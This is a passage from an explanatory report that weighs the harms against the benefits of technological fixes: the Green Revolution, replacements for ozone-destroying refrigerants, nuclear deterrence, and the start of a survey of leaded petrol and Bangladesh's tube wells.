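There is no good way to add up a falling water table, dead fish and cases of diabetes. The harms and benefits also fall on different people. Infant mortality fell most in poor households, while Punjab's small farmers are paying for deeper wells, and later generations will inherit whatever groundwater is left. Some of the harm has not happened yet. Punjab supplied nearly half the wheat and a quarter of the rice that the government bought for its food programme in 2023–24, so a sharp fall in its harvests could hurt poor families across India.

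If the crops prevented 100 million infant deaths by 2000, they would need to have caused 10 million deaths to meet the lenient threshold and 100 million to meet the strict one. If pesticides used on the new crops killed 100,000 to 300,000 people a year for 40 years, which is an assumed rate and not a measured one, the total would be 4 to 12 million deaths, and the ratio of deaths caused to deaths prevented would be 0.04 to 0.12. If the crops saved only a third as many infants, the ratio would be 0.12 to 0.36. Counting years of life instead of deaths would lower all these ratios.

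Comparing benefits and costs in dollars gives a rough check. Gollin and colleagues estimate that the developing world's GDP in 2010 was about $5 trillion higher than it would have been if the new varieties had arrived ten years later. Costs would have to reach $500 billion a year to meet the lenient threshold. North-west India lost 109 cubic kilometres of groundwater between August 2002 and October 2008, according to Scientific American, or about 18 a year. Even at $1 per cubic metre, roughly the price of desalinated seawater, replacing it would cost $18 billion a year, less than 0.4 per cent of the benefit. Nitrogen pollution is the cost most likely to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, because it affects water and the climate far beyond the farms.

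A reasonable range for the harm ratio is 0.05 to 0.4. The Green Revolution does not meet the strict threshold unless Stone is right that farmers would have grown as much food anyway, in which case it had almost no benefit to weigh against the harm. It probably meets the lenient threshold, because pesticide deaths could bring the ratio close to 0.1 before adding harm from nitrogen, groundwater and diabetes. The second conclusion is much less certain than the first.

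### Borlaug's warning and what followed

By December 1970, critics were saying that the Green Revolution had created more problems than it had solved. Borlaug replied in his Nobel lecture that problems of abundance were far better than famine. He also warned that the new crops had won "a breathing space" of about three decades before population growth outran the food supply. His warning did not extend to water or pollution. He welcomed the 70,000 private tube wells that Indian farmers had sunk in a single season, and he wanted India to more than double its nitrogen use within four years. Population growth has since slowed, and the new crops seem to have helped slow it.

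Indian government data suggested that farmers in the north-west were using groundwater faster than rain and rivers replaced it, but nobody knew the rate for the whole region until 2009, according to NASA. That year, researchers published measurements from satellites that detect small changes in gravity as water leaves the ground. *Spatially refined satellite gravimetry captures human signatures* (2026) found that losses linked to irrigation were worse than earlier estimates suggested. The Central Ground Water Board has warned that Punjab will exhaust its groundwater down to 300 metres by 2039.

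In February 2024, hundreds of farmers set off for Delhi to demand guaranteed prices for all crops, which they said would help them move away from wheat and rice. Police stopped them at the border of neighbouring Haryana. Punjab's government is now extending canals so that farmers can pump less groundwater. According to Down To Earth, the number of over-exploited areas in the state, out of 153, fell from 115 to 110 in two years.

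## What followed when ozone-destroying chemicals were replaced?

Refrigerants are the fluids that carry heat out of refrigerators and air conditioners. Around 1930, manufacturers replaced toxic refrigerants with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which turned out to damage the ozone layer, a far larger problem than the poisonings they prevented. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) later replaced CFCs and warmed the climate, but did much less damage than CFCs. The newest refrigerants, hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), barely warm the climate. They break down into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which stays in water more or less permanently but has so far done no proven harm at the levels people encounter.

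### CFCs and the ozone layer

Household refrigerators in the 1920s commonly used sulphur dioxide, methyl chloride or ammonia, all toxic, and leaks killed several people in Chicago late in the decade. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who had also developed leaded petrol, led the search for something safer. The result was a CFC, a compound of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. In 1930 Midgley inhaled a lungful of it in front of an audience of chemists and used it to blow out a candle, to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Companies later put CFCs in spray cans and insulating foam as well.

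CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they react with almost nothing, so nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them either. Over several years they drift up into the stratosphere, which holds most of the world's ozone, and ultraviolet light there breaks chlorine atoms off them. A chlorine atom pulls one of the three oxygen atoms off an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then loses that atom in a second reaction and can repeat the process, so one chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts reaches the ground.

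In 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limited CFC production. Later amendments banned it almost entirely. Countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty. But CFC-12, one of the most common CFCs, stays in the air for more than a century. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), a review by about 230 scientists, found about 2 per cent less ozone outside the polar regions than in 1964–1980, and about 5 per cent less in the southern mid-latitudes. It projects that ozone will return to 1980 levels around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

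The ozone hole that opens over Antarctica each spring varies with the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, according to the UN's weather agency (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). NOAA (2026) attributes its size to the weather and still considers the long-term recovery on track.

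The Montreal Protocol prevented much more harm than the replacement chemicals caused. In 2009, a team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman simulated a world in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, about two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that the Protocol would prevent 443 million skin cancer cases and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Both estimates probably overstate the benefit, because people would have used fewer CFCs or stayed out of the sun long before ozone loss became that severe.

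### HFCs and the climate

The first substitutes were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which are similar to CFCs but contain hydrogen. Hydroxyl radicals, very reactive molecules in the lower atmosphere, attack the carbon-hydrogen bond, so most of an HCFC breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. Some chlorine still gets there, and in 1992 governments agreed to phase out HCFCs too. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), another group of substitutes, have no chlorine, so they barely affect ozone. But their carbon-fluorine bonds absorb heat that would otherwise escape to space, and many HFCs stay in the atmosphere for years or decades.

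In 2016, HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, mainly because companies needed replacements for CFCs and HCFCs, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Without limits, annual HFC emissions would have risen from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. The resulting warming would have reached 0.3 to 0.5°C by 2100, according to NOAA's assessment.

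The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, adopted in October 2016, requires countries to cut HFC production and consumption by 80 to 85 per cent by dates between 2036 and 2047. It has 175 of a possible 198 members. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. If countries keep to the schedule, HFCs will cause only about 0.04°C of warming in 2100. That figure leaves out HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product when they make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Atmospheric measurements implied HFC-23 emissions of 17,200 tonnes in 2019, while industry and government data implied 2,200. The treaty's members discussed the gap again in November 2026 and asked for more analysis.

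Replacing CFCs with HFCs reduced warming as well as ozone loss. Both are greenhouse gases, but CFCs are stronger. A kilogram of CFC-12 warms the climate about eight times as much over a century as a kilogram of HFC-134a, the refrigerant that replaced it in cars. In 2020, a decade after the worldwide deadline for ending CFC production, ozone-depleting gases still trapped over seven times as much heat as all HFCs together (0.337 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface against 0.044). NOAA estimates that cutting ozone-depleting gases avoids 0.5 to 1°C of warming by mid-century, compared with an extreme scenario in which their emissions grow by 3 to 3.5 per cent a year.

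### HFOs and trifluoroacetic acid

HFOs also contain carbon and fluorine, but two of their carbon atoms share a double bond, which hydroxyl radicals attack quickly. The main one, HFO-1234yf, lasts about 12 days in the air, so it traps little heat. It has been in almost all new cars since 2017, according to Environmental News Network's *Replacement ‘Climate-Friendly’ Car Refrigerant Linked to Rising Forever Chemical Pollution in Europe*.

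When HFO-1234yf breaks down, a carbon atom with three fluorine atoms attached stays intact. It ends up in an intermediate compound that reacts with water in clouds to form TFA, which falls with the rain. Some HFCs and HCFCs also form TFA, but usually less of it. About 9 per cent of HFC-134a molecules become TFA, compared with practically all HFO-1234yf molecules.

Hart, Hossaini and colleagues (2026), in *Growth in Production and Environmental Deposition of Trifluoroacetic Acid*, used an atmospheric model to calculate how much trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) reached the Earth's surface from HCFCs, HFCs and some anaesthetics. They found that 335,500 tonnes did so between 2000 and 2022, with the annual amount rising from 6,800 to 21,800 tonnes. The model closely matched measurements from two Canadian ice caps, which suggests that these gases are the main source of TFA in the Arctic. It overestimated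 TFA at a third site, in Svalbard, where melting may have washed some out of the ice.

The 335,500 tonnes exclude TFA from HFOs, so most of this pollution is a side effect of replacing CFCs, not HFCs. HFOs will probably add much more. Hart and colleagues cite a projection that HFO-1234yf alone will produce 340,000 to 490,000 tonnes of TFA a year by 2050, more each year than the other gases deposited in 23 years. A University of Bristol study found that HFO-1234yf may already be the largest source of TFA in Europe.

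Making some HFOs also does a little damage to the ozone layer, because factories make them from carbon tetrachloride and some of it leaks. Carbon tetrachloride depletes ozone, but the Protocol still allows it as a raw material. NOAA warns that growing HFO production could roughly double the amount of carbon tetrachloride in the air in 2100. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that leaks of such raw materials, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

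### The dispute over TFA

The UN's Environmental Effects Assessment Panel, which advises the Protocol's members, considers TFA's present risk to people and ecosystems minimal. In its assessment, NOAA also found that concentrations in rain and seawater were generally well below known toxic levels, but it recommended further study because TFA persists.

European regulators have since become more worried. In June 2026, a committee of the European Chemicals Agency unanimously recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction and very persistent, according to ISPRA's *RAC-77* (2026). The agency said TFA "may impair fertility" and harm unborn children, as Terra Daily's *EU agency says 'forever chemical' TFA toxic for human reproduction* reports. In July, the European Food Safety Authority lowered the daily intake it considers safe because of evidence that TFA affects thyroid hormones. The new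 limit is 0.014 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, about 3.5 times lower than before, according to The Straits Times' *EU watchdog reduces safe level of exposure to ‘forever chemical’ TFA* (2026).

These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the chemicals agency's classification describes what TFA can do at some dose, while the UN panel judged the doses people and wildlife get now. For a 70-kilogram adult, the new European limit is about 1 milligram a day. Germany's health target for drinking water is 10 micrograms per litre, according to Hart and colleagues, so two litres a day at that level would supply about 2 per cent of the limit. Food adds more, since crops take up TFA from the soil.

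The stronger argument for concern is that TFA builds up and cannot practically be removed from lakes, soils or groundwater. If scientists discover in 2060 that it is more harmful than they thought, it will be too late to clean it up. Some researchers therefore call it a "planetary boundary threat", meaning that it could push the whole planet beyond safe limits. If the amount projected for 2050 were spread evenly through the roughly 500,000 cubic kilometres of rain and snow that fall each year, the concentration would be 0.7 to 1 microgram per litre. That is at most a tenth of the German target, but six to eight times the lowest published estimate of a safe concentration for wildlife. TFA would not be spread evenly, though. Hart and colleagues' model already produced 39 micrograms per litre in rain over part of Central Africa in one month of 2022, although rain is usually diluted once it reaches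 a river or lake.

### The harm ratio at each link

Nobody knows how many people toxic refrigerants would have killed if CFCs had never existed. Manufacturers would presumably have built refrigerators that leaked less, or switched to other gases. Many new refrigerators now use isobutane, which is flammable, and very few of them cause fires. A 1996 study led by Harry Slaper estimated that, even with the Protocol, CFCs would raise skin cancer rates in the United States and north-west Europe by almost 10 per cent at the peak, around 2060. Skin cancer kills over 100,000 people a year worldwide, so an increase of 5 to 10 per cent would mean roughly 5,000 to 10,000 more deaths a year. Toxic refrigerants would need to have killed about as many people to bring the harm ratio down to 1, even before counting the warming from CFCs, which is probably between 0.1 and 0.2°C. CFCs therefore probably meet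 the strict threshold, and without the Protocol they would have exceeded it many times over.

The ratio for HFCs depends on whether it includes the warming that the Kigali Amendment avoids. The amendment lowers the heat that HFCs trap in 2050 from about 0.235 to 0.095 watts per square metre, and the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat says it avoids 0.1°C of warming by mid-century. If warming is proportional to trapped heat, HFCs would cause about 0.17°C by then without the amendment and 0.07°C with it. Phasing out ozone-depleting gases avoids 0.5 to 1°C, so the ratio is 0.17 to 0.34 without the amendment and 0.07 to 0.14 with it. If preventing ozone loss was worth as much as preventing the warming, these ratios halve. They would be higher if, without the phase-out, CFC use had grown more slowly than the extreme scenario assumes.

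But the harm ratio compares the fix with a world without it, where CFCs would have warmed the climate more than HFCs have. By that standard, switching to HFCs added no warming, and the ratio is close to zero. HFC warming counts as new harm only if companies could have adopted a better substitute, such as isobutane or carbon dioxide, just as quickly.

HFOs are too new for a proper estimate. Keeping to the Kigali schedule avoids 0.26 to 0.46°C of warming by 2100, and HFOs are one of several ways to do it. If TFA never causes detectable harm, the ratio is almost zero. If there is a 10 per cent chance that TFA will do as much harm as the avoided warming would have, the ratio is 0.1 and HFOs just meet the lenient threshold. A 10 per cent chance seems high given how far current exposure is below the European limit, but nobody has published an estimate of the probability. HFOs would also look worse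 compared with substitutes that produce no TFA.

| Replacement | Harm ratio without limits on the new chemical | Harm ratio with limits |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs for toxic refrigerants | Far above 1 | Probably above 1 |
| HFCs for CFCs, counting all HFC warming | 0.17 to 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.14 |
| HFCs for CFCs, counting only additional warming | About 0 | About 0 |
| HFOs for HFCs | Probably 0 to 0.1 | No worldwide limits yet |

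### Did the problems shrink?

CFCs created a much larger problem than the one they solved, but both later replacements created smaller ones. Losing most of the ozone layer would have been a global disaster. An additional 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming would have been serious, and TFA may turn out to be a minor pollutant. A series of fixes that each cause a new problem can therefore still leave people much better off, as long as each problem is much smaller than the one before.

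The most likely reason is that chemists learned what to check. Midgley's team tested for toxicity and flammability, and had no reason to think about the stratosphere. When companies chose replacements for CFCs, they also had to consider ozone, and by the time they developed HFOs, they had to consider warming too. The Protocol helped by requiring a scientific review at least every four years. Scientists monitoring the atmosphere also detected cheating when emissions of CFC-11 rose unexpectedly after 2012, and they traced a large share of them to eastern China. Emissions fell sharply after 2018, which limited the delay in polar ozone recovery to about three years at most.

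TFA may look like a small problem only because HFOs are new. In 1939, nine years after Midgley's demonstration, CFCs looked harmless too. But nobody was studying what CFCs did in the atmosphere then, whereas scientists have been studying TFA since before HFOs went into cars. An unpleasant surprise is therefore less likely this time, though it would be harder to reverse because TFA is persistent.

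### From warning to response

CFCs had been on sale for 44 years when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that the chemicals would release chlorine in the stratosphere and destroy ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later.

Governments knew about the danger of HFCs much earlier. They included HFCs among the greenhouse gases in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, only a few years after they came into wide use. NOAA (2022) credits Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at the chemical company DuPont, with first describing how important future HFC emissions would be. Negotiations to limit HFCs through the Montreal Protocol took seven years and ended in 2016. The limits took effect in 2019 for most rich countries and in 2024 for most developing ones.

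Scientists were modelling the formation of trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) from HCFCs and HFCs by 1995, about two decades before HFOs became standard in new cars. In 2020, researchers reported a tenfold increase in TFA in Arctic ice since the 1990s. The European Commission must now decide whether to propose restrictions. Treaties came 13 years after the warning about CFCs and 19 years after the warning about HFCs, but TFA still has no treaty after 31 years.

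## Did nuclear deterrence reduce the danger of great-power war or enlarge it?

Nuclear weapons probably helped to prevent a third world war, but nobody can show how much they helped. They also made possible a war far deadlier than either world war. The expected deaths from nuclear war could be a small fraction of the deaths that deterrence prevents, or several times as many, depending mainly on how bad the worst nuclear wars would be.

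### Peace by threat of retaliation

A government deters an attack by convincing the attacker that it would lose more than it could gain. Conventional weapons often fail to deter because the attacker hopes to win quickly. Nuclear weapons remove most of that hope if enough of the victim's weapons survive the first strike to destroy the attacker's cities. This is why the United States and the Soviet Union put missiles in submarines, which are hard to find. If both sides can retaliate, neither gains by striking first, and both have a reason to avoid small clashes that might grow.

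In 1966 Weinberg, the early defender of technological fixes, wrote that the physicist Edward Teller had perhaps supplied the "nearest thing to a Quick Technological Fix" for war with the hydrogen bomb. He argued that fear for their own survival was enough to restrain leaders, even if they became no kinder or more tolerant. He admitted that this peace was fragile, partly because whoever attacked first would still have a large advantage, and he proposed civil defence as a further fix. *Beyond the Technological Fix* (Weinberg, 1978) describes a "band-aid society" that keeps applying new fixes to the problems left by old ones.

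Weinberg defended the "desperate and partial peace" of nuclear deterrence as far better than a full exchange of hydrogen bombs. But such an exchange would be impossible without the bomb, so deterrence should be compared with a world in which the great powers had only conventional weapons.

The danger is also hard to separate from the benefit, because a threat deters only if the other side thinks it might be carried out. Deterrence is therefore the clearest example of a fix that may make disasters rarer but larger.

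### Have large wars become rarer?

No great powers have fought a full-scale war with each other since 1945. American and Chinese troops fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953, but both governments kept that war limited. Wars vary so much in size that this 81-year gap is hard to interpret. The median war between states since 1823 killed about 7,900 soldiers in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. When sizes vary this much, long runs of small wars are common even if the danger of a huge one never changes.

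The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested in 2018 whether the quiet since 1945 could be such a run. He used records of 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 (Clauset 2019, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*). He called a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, as a quarter of the wars did. A large war began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, and every 2.7 years from 1914 to 1939. From 1940 to 2003, one began every 12.8 years.

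Clauset then simulated alternative histories. Each kept the real starting dates but gave every war a size drawn at random from the historical record, so that no period was inherently more dangerous than another. A lull at least as long and peaceful as the one after 1940 had a 62 per cent chance of appearing. He calculated that the real lull would have to last about a century beyond 2003 before luck became an implausible explanation. If the risk has stayed constant, there is a 43 per cent chance per century of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

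This test can miss a real change because there have been so few large wars. Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, point out that the data are equally consistent with wars of over 5 million battle deaths having become extremely rare after 1945, which is roughly what supporters of deterrence believe.

Spagat and van Weezel also divided deaths by world population, moved the dividing line from 1945 to 1950 and included civil wars. With all three changes to the test, they could reject the idea that nothing had changed. Clauset objects to dividing by population, because the world's population has grown so much that a constant number of deaths would look like a decline. Both measures are legitimate, since deaths per head are a better guide to one person's chance of dying in a war, and total deaths are a better guide to how destructive wars are.

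Other researchers have used the data to estimate when the deadliness of war changed. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, found that 1950 was the most likely point at which wars between states became less deadly. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found changes around 1910 and 1950. Part of the calm after 1950 may therefore be a return to normal after 40 unusually violent years.

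Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, criticise the list of wars used in Clauset's test. For the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, it includes a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states, so it contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. This makes the past look more peaceful than it was. Using a broader list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, they found that wars began much less often after 1950.

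Large wars have probably become rarer, but those that start can still escalate. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) examines yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. A war was about as likely to become ten times deadlier from one year to the next as ten times less deadly. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, but wars between states did not.

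### How much credit nuclear weapons deserve

A decline that began around 1950 fits the theory of deterrence, since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, but it also fits other explanations. Spagat and colleagues emphasise the Korean War, in which each side tried to conquer the other's half of the country and failed at terrible cost. In their view, the superpowers learned from this to contain each other instead. Trade, alliances, democracy and the United Nations may also have helped.

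Studies that compare pairs of countries to help isolate the effect of nuclear weapons have produced conflicting results. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war drop steeply when both countries have nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used methods they considered more appropriate and found that such pairs were not significantly less likely to go to war, whereas earlier work had implied that they were 2.7 million times less likely.

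There is very little data to settle this question. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, which makes only 36 pairs, most of which had little reason to fight anyway. A single case, such as the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan in the Kargil district of Kashmir, can change the result of a statistical comparison. With so few cases, a study could find no significant difference even if deterrence had an effect.

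Nuclear weapons may also push conflict into other countries. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to fight indirectly, as the superpowers did when they armed opposing sides in civil wars. Deaths in wars that would not otherwise have happened count among the harms of nuclear weapons. But if indirect wars replaced direct ones between great powers, they may have saved lives overall.

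It is also uncertain whether the bomb makes its owners more aggressive. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict when only one country in a pair had nuclear weapons, and they think this is because countries expand their interests after getting the bomb. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, shows that their result depends heavily on how they set up their statistical analysis.

### The danger of nuclear war

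The world has come close to nuclear war several times. Spagat and colleagues cite historical research showing that the Korean War nearly became nuclear. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union almost went to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system warned of five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In 1995, Russian radar operators briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack.

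These incidents show that warning systems fail, but not how likely war is. In each false alarm, someone noticed the mistake in time, but it is hard to know whether the next person would have done the same. Researchers therefore ask experts for estimates.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such survey, run for the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate forecasting record, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among the experts and 1 per cent among the superforecasters. Participants typically spent nine hours on the project. Most lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few lived in East Asia.

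The experts saw a war between Russia and NATO as the most likely cause of a nuclear catastrophe, but only by a small margin. They put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25 per cent and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of such a catastrophe. Less worried participants pointed to the long success of deterrence and to better safety mechanisms.

A nuclear war could kill far more than 10 million people, and most of the deaths could come from famine. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would spread around the world and block sunlight. Crops would fail even in countries that took no part in the war. *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022) estimated that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one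 between the United States and Russia. Its scenarios range from 5 million to 150 million tonnes of soot. Scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, and the death toll would also depend on how well governments shared the remaining food.

### The harm ratio for deterrence

A 5 per cent chance over the 21 years from 2024 to 2045 is about 0.24 per cent a year. The expected toll would be 24,000 deaths a year if the catastrophe killed 10 million people, and 2.4 million a year if it killed 1 billion.

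The world wars provide a rough measure of the harm that deterrence might prevent. The Second World War killed about 80 million people, the figure Williams and colleagues use, and the First killed perhaps 20 million. Together, they average 1 million deaths a year over the century that ended in 1945, which included long periods of great-power peace, or about 2.2 million a year over 1900 to 1945. The table uses 1 million, on the generous assumption that nuclear weapons prevent all of these deaths.

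| Average deaths in a nuclear catastrophe | Expected deaths a year (experts' 5%) | Harm ratio (experts' 5%) | Harm ratio (superforecasters' 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 24,000 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 100 million | 240,000 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 1 billion | 2.4 million | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 billion | 12 million | 12 | 2.4 |

The result depends mostly on the worst outcomes, even if they are unlikely. Suppose nine out of ten nuclear catastrophes would kill 20 million people and the tenth would kill 5 billion. The average would be 518 million deaths, with over 96 per cent of them coming from the tenth case. Using the experts' probability, the harm ratio is about 1.3, but it would be 0.05 without the tenth case.

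Williams and colleagues also report a 2022 tournament in which forecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least a tenth by 2050. The median estimate was 3.4 per cent among 12 experts and 1.8 per cent among 88 superforecasters. A tenth of the population is about 800 million people, so these forecasts imply at least 960,000 and 500,000 expected deaths a year respectively, or harm ratios of roughly 1 and 0.5.

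But the forecasts are inconsistent with each other. Superforecasters in 2022 gave a higher annual probability to a war that killed 800 million people than superforecasters in 2024 gave to a war that killed 10 million. Any war that kills 800 million also kills 10 million, so the two groups cannot both be right. The 2022 tournament began only months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but the inconsistency is still a reason not to take the exact percentages seriously.

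The estimate of the benefit could be wrong in either direction. If nuclear weapons account for only half of the peace, every ratio doubles. But a third world war with modern conventional weapons might have killed more people than the second, which would lower the ratios.

Deterrence probably meets the lenient threshold. To meet it, an average catastrophe would need to kill about 41 million people at the experts' probability, or about 210 million at the superforecasters'. The strict threshold would require averages of about 410 million and 2.1 billion, respectively, and the evidence is too weak to show whether deterrence meets it. A government can't use the ratio to decide whether to disarm today, because its rivals might keep their weapons.

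### Why survival so far is weak evidence

Eighty-one years without a catastrophe is too short a record to show that the danger under deterrence is small. If the risk had been 0.24 per cent every year since 1945, the chance of getting this far without a catastrophe would have been 82 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would still have been 44 per cent. The record can rule out a very high risk, such as 5 per cent a year, but it can't reliably distinguish a small risk from one four times as large.

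Wars that would kill everyone pose a further problem, because nobody would be left to record them. If there were 1,000 planets like Earth, and the yearly risk of such a war were 0.1 per cent on half of them and 2 per cent on the other half, about 461 of the safer planets and 97 of the more dangerous ones would still have people on them after 81 years. People on all 558 planets would see the same record, with no such war in it. This is a form of selection bias, since only the survivors can examine the evidence.

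Philosophers disagree about what the survivors should conclude. Some think survival is still some evidence of safety, because 83 per cent of the surviving planets are safer ones. Others think it is no evidence at all, because the survivors could never have observed the alternative.

The problem is much less serious for smaller wars. Billions of people would survive a nuclear war that killed 10 million, so the absence of one since 1945 is ordinary evidence, and so is the absence of any nuclear attack since then. Even the famine that Xia and colleagues describe might leave about 3 billion people alive. Survival is therefore least informative about the deadliest wars, which matter most to the harm ratio. False alarms are useful evidence because people live through them and can study what went wrong.

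### Arms control in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, note that this left the two countries without such a limit for the first time in decades. They also mention reports of an informal agreement to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked.

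President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The American government wants a new agreement that also includes China, but formal negotiations have not begun. On 19 November, Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, called this "useful but woefully insufficient". The three countries, with Britain and France, have held formal nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

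The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues would probably not have been much reassured either, since the median participant did not think summits between rivals changed the risk. They had more faith in practical measures. They thought a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would reduce the risk of a catastrophe by 25 per cent, and gave it a 15 per cent chance of being built. They thought six such policies together would halve the risk.

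## Which other fixes backfired, and which did not?

Leaded petrol did far more harm than good, and drinking-water wells in Bangladesh may have done about as much harm as good. The 2020 cut in sulphur from ship fuel probably prevents more deaths than it causes, but it also adds enough warming to matter. Smallpox vaccination, the oral polio vaccine and oral rehydration therapy (a drink of water, sugar and salts for people with diarrhoea) did very little harm compared with the tens of millions of deaths or cases of paralysis they prevented.

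These six cases illustrate the range of outcomes, but they can't give a rate, because three were chosen for the harm they caused and three for being famous successes. Published collections of cases have a similar problem. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) covers leaded petrol, mercury poisoning in Japan and pesticides that sterilised the men who used them. Its editors were looking for hazards, so it is little help in estimating how often technologies in general turn out to be hazardous.

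| Fix | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold | Warning | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Met | Met | 1924 | National bans, complete in 2021 |
| Tube wells in Bangladesh | Uncertain | Met | 1993 | Mass testing of wells from about 2000 |
| Low-sulphur ship fuel | Probably not met | Probably met | 2009 or earlier | None |
| Oral rehydration therapy | Not met | Not met | 1980s | Weaker salt solution, 2002 |
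| Smallpox vaccination | Not met | Not met | 1978, for stored virus | Stocks limited to two laboratories by 1984 |
| Oral polio vaccine | Not met | Not met | 1960s | Partial withdrawal in 2016, safer vaccine in 2021 |

### Leaded petrol

An engine knocks when some of the fuel explodes before the flame from the spark plug reaches it. Knocking damages the engine, and carmakers could avoid it only by compressing the fuel less, which wasted some of its energy. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, who later developed CFCs, found that a small amount of tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923.

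The lead left the exhaust as fine particles, which people inhaled or swallowed with dust. Lead damages children's brains, and in adults it raises blood pressure and the risk of heart disease. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which ran the campaign against leaded petrol, says that ending its use in vehicles will prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year, according to NDTV's *Leaded Petrol Use Eradicated Globally, Will Prevent 1.2 Million Premature Deaths* (2021). UNEP also claims a saving of $2.44 trillion a year. East Coast Radio's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* traces that figure to a 2010 study led by scientists at California State University, Northridge. Any estimate of the savings depends heavily on how economists price a lost IQ point.

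The benefit of leaded petrol was mostly financial. The world burns about 1.5 trillion litres of petrol a year. If lead saved a fifth of that, at a dollar a litre, it would be worth $300 billion a year and the harm ratio would be about 8. But refiners eventually found other ways to prevent knocking. If these cost 5 cents more per litre, lead would be worth only $75 billion a year and the ratio would be over 30. Leaded petrol therefore meets the strict threshold even if UNEP's figure is several times too high. The ratio counts only the harm from lead, not the other harms of cars.

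In October 1924, soon after leaded petrol was introduced, five workers died after inhaling tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and doctors warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the public. Sales stopped in 1925 but resumed the next year, after a government committee found no grounds for a ban. Rich countries began removing lead in the 1970s. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* (2021), 117 countries still used leaded petrol less than 20 years before the final phase-out. Algeria, the last country to use it, ran out of supplies in July 2021. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

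### Tube wells in Bangladesh

Until the 1970s, most people in rural Bangladesh drank from ponds and rivers, and bacteria in the water caused diarrhoea that killed many children. The government and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, began installing tube wells with hand pumps to reach cleaner water underground. Families then paid for millions more, and by the late 1990s over 90 per cent of the population drank from wells.

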